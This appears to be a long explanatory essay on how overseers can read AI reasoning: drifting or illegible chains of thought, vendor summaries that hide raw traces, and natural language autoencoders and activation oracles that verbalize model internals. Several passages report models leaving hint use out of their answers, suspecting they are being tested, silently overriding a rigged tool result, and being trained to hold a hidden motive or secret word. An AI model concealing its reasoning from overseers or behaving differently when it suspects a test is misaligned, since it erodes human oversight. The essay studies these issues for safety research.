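The judge may also have contributed to the problem. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar trouble reproducing illegible traces with open models, and describes limits on what AI judges can detect. Its author adds, in a comment on Jose's work, that different judges gave inconsistent scores and might be marking down Chinese words that made sense in context.

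Shorthand can also mislead, because it can look like a compressed language without saving any tokens. DeepSeek penalized a later model, V3.2, for long traces, and the model's notes get terser as they go on, with missing verbs and spaces. In one example from an essay on the forum LessWrong, a puzzle about events named after animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", which turned each word from one token into two. By the essay's count, one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out.

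The essay concludes that the model was imitating how people write hurried notes. In one trace, a Chinese phrase for "also don't know" ended in the wrong character, a homophone of the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, but a model picks tokens instead of typing, so the mistake supports the essay's conclusion. The evidence is a few passages from one model, and the token count tests only the abbreviations, not the dropped verbs. Still, a reader who knows how people take notes could follow most of the reasoning.

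OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, is harder to explain this way. Its traces contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and words like "vantage", "marinade" and "overshadow" keep turning up where they make no ordinary sense. Researchers who compared o3's traces with web text found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. They also found that the odd words were more common in answers to science questions than in tests for deception, so the words weren't simply a reaction to suspicious test questions. Nostalgebraist, who doubted the R1 results, accepts that o3 is strange.

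Some of this may also be damage. One of the researchers who studied o3 reports that the endless repetition seems to come mostly from safety training, which OpenAI applied after training the model to solve problems. Earlier versions repeated themselves less but already used words in unusual senses. Those unusual senses would be drift, which an overseer might find harder to deal with than token soup, because a reader has no reason to look up a word that looks familiar but means something else (translators call this a false friend).

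Researchers disagree about whether drift is the default. Some expect it wherever developers reward only answers, because that training gives models no reason to use words in their usual senses. They point to R1-Zero, and argue that labs with readable traces have probably trained them to be readable, on purpose or by accident. Others think o3 is an exception caused by a poor starting point or a poor training setup. They note that models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others write much plainer traces, even though some are more capable than o3 and probably had more training of the same kind. They also object that no observation could count against the first view if every readable trace can be attributed to hidden training.

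That complaint seems fair, but it doesn't show that the first view is wrong. To settle the question, someone would have to train several models from different starting points for right answers alone, and track what their words mean during training. DeepSeek's experiment with the small model comes closest, and its language did drift once nothing constrained it. But the researchers counted words in the wrong language and didn't measure whether familiar words had taken on new meanings.

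Evidence from OpenAI's more recent models is also inconclusive. According to the company's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55 percent of that model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they became more common when the model was stuck in a loop, so the same trace may contain both shorthand and damage.

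Developers who want to prevent all this have to be careful about what they penalize, because punishing a model for what it writes in its trace can remove the words without changing the behavior. They could also have the model reason without words. Wang and colleagues mention methods that another group proposed in 2024, in which the model feeds its activations, a list of numbers, directly back into itself at each step instead of choosing a token. This leaves no trace to read, so an overseer who wants an account in words has to get one from somewhere else.

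## What do summaries of reasoning leave out?

Even when a model writes a reasoning trace, most overseers can't read it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers summaries of their commercial models' traces instead of the raw text, so customers can't check the summaries against the originals.

### What the companies show

The three companies describe their practice in guides for developers, and the table shows what those guides said in early December 2026. OpenAI's guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, and Anthropic's *Thinking* covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. Google's guide covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series but not Gemini 4, so it may not reflect the company's current practice.

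| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request |
| Writer of the summary | A "summarizer" that the guide doesn't describe | A different model from the one that reasoned | Not stated |
| Reason for hiding the trace | Not stated | "preventing misuse" | Not stated |

OpenAI's guide mentions distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. To guard against this, the company discards stored reasoning if a customer switches to a less capable model or if another organization tries to reuse that reasoning. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer.

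Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the reasoning. Google goes further and advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the summary to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". Google's advice overstates what a summary can show, because even a full trace often doesn't show how a model reached its answer, and the summary is only a condensed version of that trace.

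Some reasoning never reaches the summary. Anthropic may withhold parts of a trace for safety reasons and return an encrypted block with no readable text. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its documentation, says that some kinds of thought, such as images, may have no text summary. A developer's software can detect these gaps, but its users will know about them only if the developer shows them.

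OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary of a model's reasoning about a request for the capital of France. The model's answer is six words long, and the summary is 74. The summary's first-person narrator calls the question straightforward, considers adding "just a hint of that charm" and decides to avoid "extra fluff". OpenAI labels the text as a summary, but the first person makes it read like the model's own thinking, much as fluent translations, in Venuti's view, pass for originals.

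According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models released in 2025 returned summaries. At first the company summarized only long traces. A forum thread, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes the system card for Claude 4, the report Anthropic published with the models, according to which around 5 percent of thought processes were long enough to need summarizing. Commenters noticed that the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer gave such a figure. According to the current documentation, raw traces are never returned.

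The thread began because a user thought Opus 4.6 was showing its full reasoning. Some people replied that this was a summary, one guessed that it usually wasn't, and another felt the text appeared too quickly for a second model to have written it. According to the current documentation, Opus 4.6 returns summaries, but their first few lines are more detailed than the rest, which probably added to the confusion. Although the people in the thread knew a good deal about reasoning models, they couldn't tell a summary from a trace by reading it.

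### Berman's list

In 1985, the French translator Antoine Berman published a list of twelve ways translators tend to deform a text, illustrated mostly with examples from novels. He thought these tendencies affected every translator, including those who tried to resist them. Several of them describe what a summarizer could do to a reasoning trace.

Suppose a model has to work out how long a bridge stayed open before its first closure, and writes:

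> opened 1931? or 1932. say 1932. closed 1987, so 55. wait, they want the first closure. 1978 I think. 46. not sure about 1978 though. 46.

A summarizer might turn this into "The bridge opened in 1932 and first closed in 1978, so it stayed open for 46 years." The summary gives the right argument for the model's answer and is much easier to read.

Berman's first tendency is rationalization, which means rearranging sentences into the order the translator thinks they should have. One of his examples is a French translator of Dostoevsky who thought it was impossible to reproduce the original's tangled sentences. The bridge summary puts the two dates first and the subtraction after them. It leaves out the false start, so the reader doesn't learn that the model nearly answered a different question.

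A tidy summary could leave out the most important step in a reasoning trace. In the geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied, that step was discovering a wrong sign in the position of one point. The summary would give the correct position at the start.

Researchers sometimes ask for summaries that leave out failed attempts. One prompt in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) asks a model to turn a trace into at most seven steps and to "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts". A prompt in *ODSA* (2026) asks for "the logic, not the search", and allows an abandoned route only if ruling it out is part of the argument. These instructions make sense for someone who wants to reuse a method or check a proof, but an overseer may want to know what the model tried and why it stopped. Another prompt in *RAG over Thinking Traces* asks for the mistakes and an explanation of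 why they were tempting, so a summarizer can report false starts when asked.

Clarification is Berman's term for making definite what the original left indefinite. The trace goes back and forth between 1931 and 1932 for one date and treats another, 1978, as uncertain, but the summary presents both as facts. The *ODSA* prompt partly addresses this by requiring the summarizer to mark unsupported claims in the trace "(asserted)" rather than invent a justification. A reader would learn from that mark that the trace gives no evidence for 1978, but not that the trace treats the date as uncertain. Clarification can also affect single words. When a model like o3 uses "overshadow" in a nonstandard sense, the summarizer has to guess the meaning, and the reader sees an ordinary word with no sign that it is a guess.

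Berman faults translators for "ennoblement", which means turning an inelegant original into elegant sentences. The bridge trace reads like someone thinking aloud with half the facts, but its summary reads like an entry in a reference book. Readers may well trust the summary more because of this style, although it is based on no more information about the bridge.

Berman also complained that translations lose rhythm. He cites a French translation of a passage by Faulkner that has 22 punctuation marks where the original has four. A trace has a rhythm too, since the model may move quickly through one part and repeat itself in another. Boppana and colleagues found that the moments when a model reconsiders are a modest sign of doubt. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one person looking for errors in traces searched the repetitive parts first. A summary that mentions each point once removes the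 repetition that guided this search.

The last tendency on the list concerns books in more than one language. In Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*, a German novel, the hero and a Russian woman talk to each other in French, so a translator into French risks making their conversation sound like the rest of the book. Berman praises Maurice Betz's French version for avoiding this. An all-English summary of a trace that mixes English and Chinese loses the difference between the languages. Foreign words can be a sign that a model is stuck in a loop, so removing them could hide a useful warning.

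Berman valued strangeness in a novel for its own sake, but an overseer needs it only when it reveals something about the process, and much of it doesn't. DeepSeek-R1, for example, apparently had its answer to the "New World Order" question before it went through the options. The summary "the model recalled the answer" would be shorter than the trace and arguably more faithful. But the summarizer has only the text, so it would probably report that the model compared the options carefully.

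### How much goes missing?

People outside the companies can't easily measure how often summaries distort reasoning, because they don't have the traces. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported that hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries shown in their place. Summaries are expected to be less detailed, so this doesn't show whether they distorted anything. Most other evidence comes from summaries of other kinds of text.

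*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Models may leave out details that limit a finding, such as who took part in a trial, which makes the finding sound broader than it was. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

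All these models are at least a year and a half old, and a trace isn't a scientific paper, so the percentages are weak evidence about the summaries that companies now display. But a summary of a trace could easily contain the same error. A model may write that a formula works for 1, 2 and 3 and that it will assume the rest. If the summary reads "the formula holds for all whole numbers", an overseer won't see the one remark that would have prompted a check.

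Asking a summarizer to check its work may make its summaries more accurate but also lead it to leave more out. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five models. The human summaries won 68 percent of the comparisons on faithfulness. When the models drafted a summary and then corrected it, the human win rate fell to 64 percent. The paper suggests that models tend to cut content they are unsure of when they revise. That is sensible when summarizing a news story, but the uncertain passages in a reasoning trace may be the ones an overseer most needs to see.

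Many users see only the answer, because all three companies now leave out the summary too unless the developer requests it (Anthropic's older models are an exception). In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared traces with answers in 12 open models, whose traces anyone can read, to measure what the answers leave out. He gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint favored. He searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

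| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So the answer mentioned the hint in only about 37 percent of the cases where the trace did. The models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in the trace in 19.6 percent of cases, compared with 93.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned no hints in its 819 answers. The kind of hint also mattered. Models that followed a professor's opinion usually acknowledged it in the answer, but those that used information they weren't supposed to have usually mentioned it only in the trace.

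Young thinks this is more likely a result of training than of concealment. If developers reward only correct answers, training doesn't push the model to include everything from the trace in its answer. An answer also serves a different purpose from a summary, and many users would rather not read about every influence on it.

The method probably exaggerates the difference. Young searched for words like "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which are much more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. He also counted every case in which the model picked the hinted option, even when it would have made the same mistake without a hint. Neither problem explains why GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answers, but both make the 55.4 percent figure uncertain.

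A summary may lack information because the model left it out of the trace or because the summarizer dropped it. In Jia and colleagues' tests, one model disclosed 54 percent of hints in its traces. If a summarizer kept 90 percent of those disclosures, readers would learn of about 49 percent of the hints. If it kept only 37 percent, as in Young's answers, they would learn of about 20 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for the companies' own summarizers. Researchers could at least test the general problem with open models by summarizing their traces and counting how many hints, doubts and changes of mind survive.

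### Why summarize at all?

The simplest reason to summarize reasoning is its length. OpenAI says its models can write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem. A trace of 30,000 tokens is roughly 20,000 words, which takes more than an hour to read. In *When the Chain Breaks*, people who had to find errors in long traces complained that there was no summary.

Traces can also contain things that companies have good reason not to show. A model may copy a name or a password from a document into its trace. Davies and Bearman point out that models sometimes write dangerous information in a trace but leave it out of the answer, and that other developers could use published traces to train their own models.

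A summarizer can protect privacy and safety without being vague about the reasoning. It could leave out a password, or the instructions for making a poison, and still report that the model changed its answer twice. Trade secrets are harder to reconcile with oversight, because a detailed account of how a model solved a hard problem would help a competitor as well as an overseer. A company that wants to protect its methods therefore has a reason to leave detail out of its summaries. The companies don't explain in their guides whether they do this.

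Davies and Bearman propose giving raw traces to a limited group, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Without raw traces, outsiders can't reproduce the legibility or faithfulness scores that a company reports for its own models. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment run in early 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Google DeepMind says it may grant similar access when a particular safety question calls for it.

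Other customers can at least find out how much a summary condenses, because OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens each request used. If the trace has 20,000 tokens and the summary has 400, the summary is 2 percent as long. The missing text may be mostly repetition, or it may include the point where the model guessed a date.

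## Can a description of a model's internal state be checked by translating it back?

A verbalizer works from a model's activations, so it might report what the model left out of its trace, which a summarizer can't do. But nobody can judge whether an English description of several thousand numbers is right by looking at the numbers. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they have a questionnaire translated into a language they don't read. They usually use back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the questionnaire back into the researchers' language, and they compare the result with the original.

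### What back-translation catches

The psychologist Richard Brislin set out back-translation as a method for cross-cultural research in 1970, and medical researchers also use it for patient questionnaires. It catches obvious errors. If "the last four weeks" in the original comes back as "the last four months", one of the translators has made a mistake, though it may have been the second.

Back-translation is less good at catching a bad translation that stays close to the original words. Suppose an English questionnaire about depression asks "Do you feel blue?" and the translator writes "Fühlen Sie sich blau?" In German, "blau" is slang for drunk. The second translator may recognize the English idiom and write "Do you feel blue?", which matches the original exactly. A better translation, "Fühlen Sie sich niedergeschlagen?", might come back as "Do you feel dejected?" and look worse. Dorothée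 Behr, a German survey researcher, criticized the method for this reason in 2017.

Brislin gave three reasons why a back-translation can match the original even when the translation is poor. The two translators may share rules for handling words that have no real equivalent. The second translator may be good at making sense of bad writing. The first translator may keep the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless to people who speak only the new language. The first two reasons have close counterparts in language models.

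### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use back-translation to train a verbalizer as well as to score it. Their natural language autoencoder uses three copies of one language model:

1. The first copy, which never changes, reads some text. Researchers record its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to a standard length.
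2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces its own list of numbers, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring AR(z) closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the difference small.

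The loss, which is the quantity training reduces, is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars with the square mean that one subtracts the lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average.

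Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.4) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared error for each is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The verbalizers Anthropic trained for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

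The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the verbalizer began producing garbled text while the FVE rose, because the reconstructor had learned to decode it. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off partway and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from what it had learned.

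The descriptions are fluent because Claude's summaries were. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases. The warm start trains something like a human simulator, with Claude in place of the human, and the later training has to turn it into something closer to a direct translator.

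### Checks from outside

The best support for the method comes from cases where researchers checked a description by another method. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, the kind of map used in the addition study, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model reported 491, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive.

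In another case, the descriptions helped uncover a translation mistake in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning that language well before the answer began, sometimes before anything in the message hinted at it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples.

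The researchers also edited a description to test whether the model's behavior would change to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house", but some read "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

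The edit shows that the description picked out something that affects the rhyme, but putting "mouse" into an activation might just make a model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often, but a random change to the activation had less effect. They conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward.

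Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the edit may work like telling the model in an extra prompt that even numbers are penalized. If so, it shows that the state affects the choice but not that the state is a belief. The behavior is also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

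A verbalizer would help overseers most if it revealed things the model hasn't written. Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive coding, the model never expressed a suspicion that it was being tested, but descriptions of its internal state showed signs of that suspicion in 16 percent of cases. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and under 1 percent in real conversations.

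Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they strengthened a representation of being tested in the model's activations and fell when they weakened that representation. When they rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences may be noise. Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. They seem right, but the measure would still help a developer who wants tests to resemble real use.

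The percentages mean little. The researchers looked at descriptions for 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In a blackmail scenario, this gave a lower rate than reading what the model had written, because the model's suspicion that it was being tested took up a small part of a long response.

In a more practical test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a verbalizer and less than 3 percent with other tools.

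### False names and true themes

Verbalizers also confabulate, stating false things about the text the model was reading. In the descriptions for Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64 percent of claims about themes, but only 28 percent of claims about named people and things and 24 percent of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighboring tokens, because recurring claims are more often true.

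*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the verbalizers' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. However, a separate model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

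One of their examples shows how both can be true. A text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description calls him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the reader learns that the text is giving somebody's real name, and two of the invented surnames look a bit like Grizzell.

The error rates may overstate how often the verbalizers were wrong. A language model judged the claims and counted a claim as unsupported if the text up to that point didn't support it. A correct claim about what the model being described was about to write could therefore count as an error.

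The evidence is mixed on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues trained new verbalizers for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and graders, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

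### Better writing, less content

In Anthropic's runs, the verbalizer's writing got steadily worse during training. The researchers worried that it might be hiding a code in its wording, so they had descriptions rewritten and gave them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their meaning. But rewriting them to be coherent, or condensing them into two or three sentences, lowered the FVE a lot.

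A paraphrase keeps every claim and changes the words, whereas a coherence rewrite removes claims that contradict each other. An editor who made the description of Jonn Hart's name coherent would have to keep one name and drop the other two. The sentence would read better, but it would hide the verbalizer's uncertainty about the name, and the reconstructor might lose the hint of Grizzell. Nobody reports trying this on that description. Researchers could measure the loss, whereas Berman could only illustrate what tidying does to a novel.

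The FVE reflects what the reconstructor can use, and a false name can be useful to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider the drop unsurprising because any rewrite that deletes text is likely to lower the score. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions in a description can carry information about the activation, and that tidying them up for readers loses some of it, but not that incoherent descriptions are truer.

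Some of the bad writing is avoidable. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out one step when calculating the verbalizer's reward. Training was slower, but the writing was better and more coherent at the same FVE.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward more fundamentally. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is the same as the average of all four. The description therefore doesn't improve a reconstructor's single best guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for being partly informative. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor learns the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three models, writing defects increased during training by 0.23 to 0.32 per description, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 under the usual method, and unsupported claims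 stayed near or below their starting level. The descriptions were about as informative as before, but 61 to 73 percent of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld argue that the round trip tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation accurately. Their example is a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, and a reconstructor might do equally well with either, but only the first shows how Texas came into the model's reasoning. To find out whether an activation plays the role a description gives it, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output, as they did with the rabbit.

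Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a verbalizer for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Each description was scored by how close its reconstruction came to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than copies of itself with one claim made false 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result could be chance. Changing a single token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, and the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation.

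This test may make the method look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's description was true. Lek and colleagues found that about 93 percent of claims from the verbalizer Anthropic released for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and no reconstructor could be expected to do better with the original.

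Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2 percent of them. This is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text. However, another researcher, working with a larger Qwen model, replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once. This lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.07 for rewriting the topics and style, even though about 90 percent of those specifics were already false. Both results could hold if changing one name matters little while the other specifics still point the same way. In either case, an overseer can't use the score to tell which names are right.

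### Starting from false descriptions

In July 2026, two researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses. They trained verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed what Claude wrote for the warm start.

The researchers first ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence, but the main training removed it within 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run. They think this happened because descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Next they had Claude express a love of Carthage in everything it wrote. By the end, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it. The training is therefore good at removing irrelevant material.

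It is much worse at removing falsehoods. In the last experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage. For an advertisement for a workshop in Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the verbalizers were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged their claims about 1,000 new passages.

| | Normal start | False start |
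|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer with the false start ended up almost as good at the round trip as the normal one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims about the text were false. The researchers call such claims "implausible", even when they sound convincing. Training also made the normal verbalizer less accurate, which is consistent with Lek and colleagues' findings.

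Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had. Even their normal verbalizer was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the experiment can't show how often a verbalizer for a large model is wrong. But it does show that a verbalizer's descriptions can have a high FVE even when they are almost entirely false. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer was much more accurate with an FVE of only 0.61, which also suggests that a higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, although scores for different models aren't strictly comparable.

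The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that most of the reconstruction's accuracy comes from a few true details. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and earlier work had found that the reconstructor relies mainly on the final paragraph of a description, which is about that word. A verbalizer the researchers trained only on final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

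The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude invents one sort of thing about textiles and another about Beethoven, the reconstructor can learn which invention goes with which subject. This is Brislin's first worry, that the two translators share a rule. The researchers didn't test this directly, but Dingeto saw something similar in an artificial setting where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, most of that reliance disappeared, while reliance on true claims remained.

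Using a separate reconstructor, one that wasn't trained with the verbalizer, is a sensible precaution against the two sharing a private code. But it may not help much with the verbalizers Anthropic has released, because Denamganaï had another model reword their descriptions and found little sign of such a code.

### Does the description add to the text?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the descriptions are. An overseer usually has that text already, so a verbalizer is worth using only if it adds information beyond it.

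Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raised this question about two earlier kinds of verbalizer, which didn't use a round trip. When asked for facts such as a country's currency, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations was right 64 percent of the time on average, and an untrained one was right 38 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64 percent when given only the text and the question.

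They then taught a model facts about invented people that the verbalizer had not learned. When both the people and their attributes were made up, neither verbalizer got any of the facts right. They also tried the reverse, teaching the verbalizer the facts and giving it activations from a model that had never learned them. One verbalizer still named the favorite food it had been taught 45 percent of the time. It must have recognized the person's name and answered from its own memory instead of from the activations.

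There is better evidence for natural language autoencoders. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify things like the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The activations evidently contained information the model couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essays alone, so a more capable reader could find the clues in the text.

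Secrets a model learned in training are a clearer case because they need not appear in the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which revealed the word for most of the models.

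### Asking instead of reading

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a similar game in *Activation Oracles* to demonstrate a verbalizer that receives activations together with a question in ordinary language, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. An overseer can therefore ask about a particular concern that a description might not mention.

An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted than to an oracle's yes to a question about Russian.

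Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a partial check that doesn't need a reconstructor. They asked an oracle the same question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word game, 46.6 percent of single answers were right, compared with 94.3 percent of answers that passed this check. But only 19.4 percent of cases passed, and the check can't catch a mistake the oracle makes every time.

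### Rewarding true claims

Developers could also reward verbalizers for making accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained verbalizers in the usual way for 500 iterations, then for another 50 with a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid most errors by making empty claims such as "the model is processing text", which is Denamganaï's example of a statement that is true of every activation.

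They also found that longer training on the round trip isn't always better. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which method a model had used on a mathematics problem.

The judge can reward only claims that someone can check against the text, and an overseer could check those without a verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing's results don't show whether a verbalizer that becomes more accurate about names and quotations also becomes more accurate about what the model suspects or intends.

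Dingeto's solution is to train the model being described. During training, small predictors keep chosen facts easy to read from the activations, so that an independent probe can later check a verbalizer's claims about them. In a model with 160 million parameters, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without this training. But the developers have to choose the facts in advance and need a way to label them.

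## Are readers misled by fluent explanations?

A false description does harm only if somebody believes it. Before most people had seen a chain of thought, machine translation researchers had begun studying how readily readers believe fluent but wrong text.

### Fluency and adequacy

People who evaluate machine translation often score each sentence separately for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning it keeps. The German sentence "Die Bank hat den Kredit abgelehnt" means that the bank turned down the loan. Translating it as "The bank has approved the loan" would get full marks for fluency but very few for adequacy, while "The bank has the credit refused" would score low on fluency and high on adequacy. To score adequacy, a judge needs to be able to read the German or have a reliable translation for comparison.

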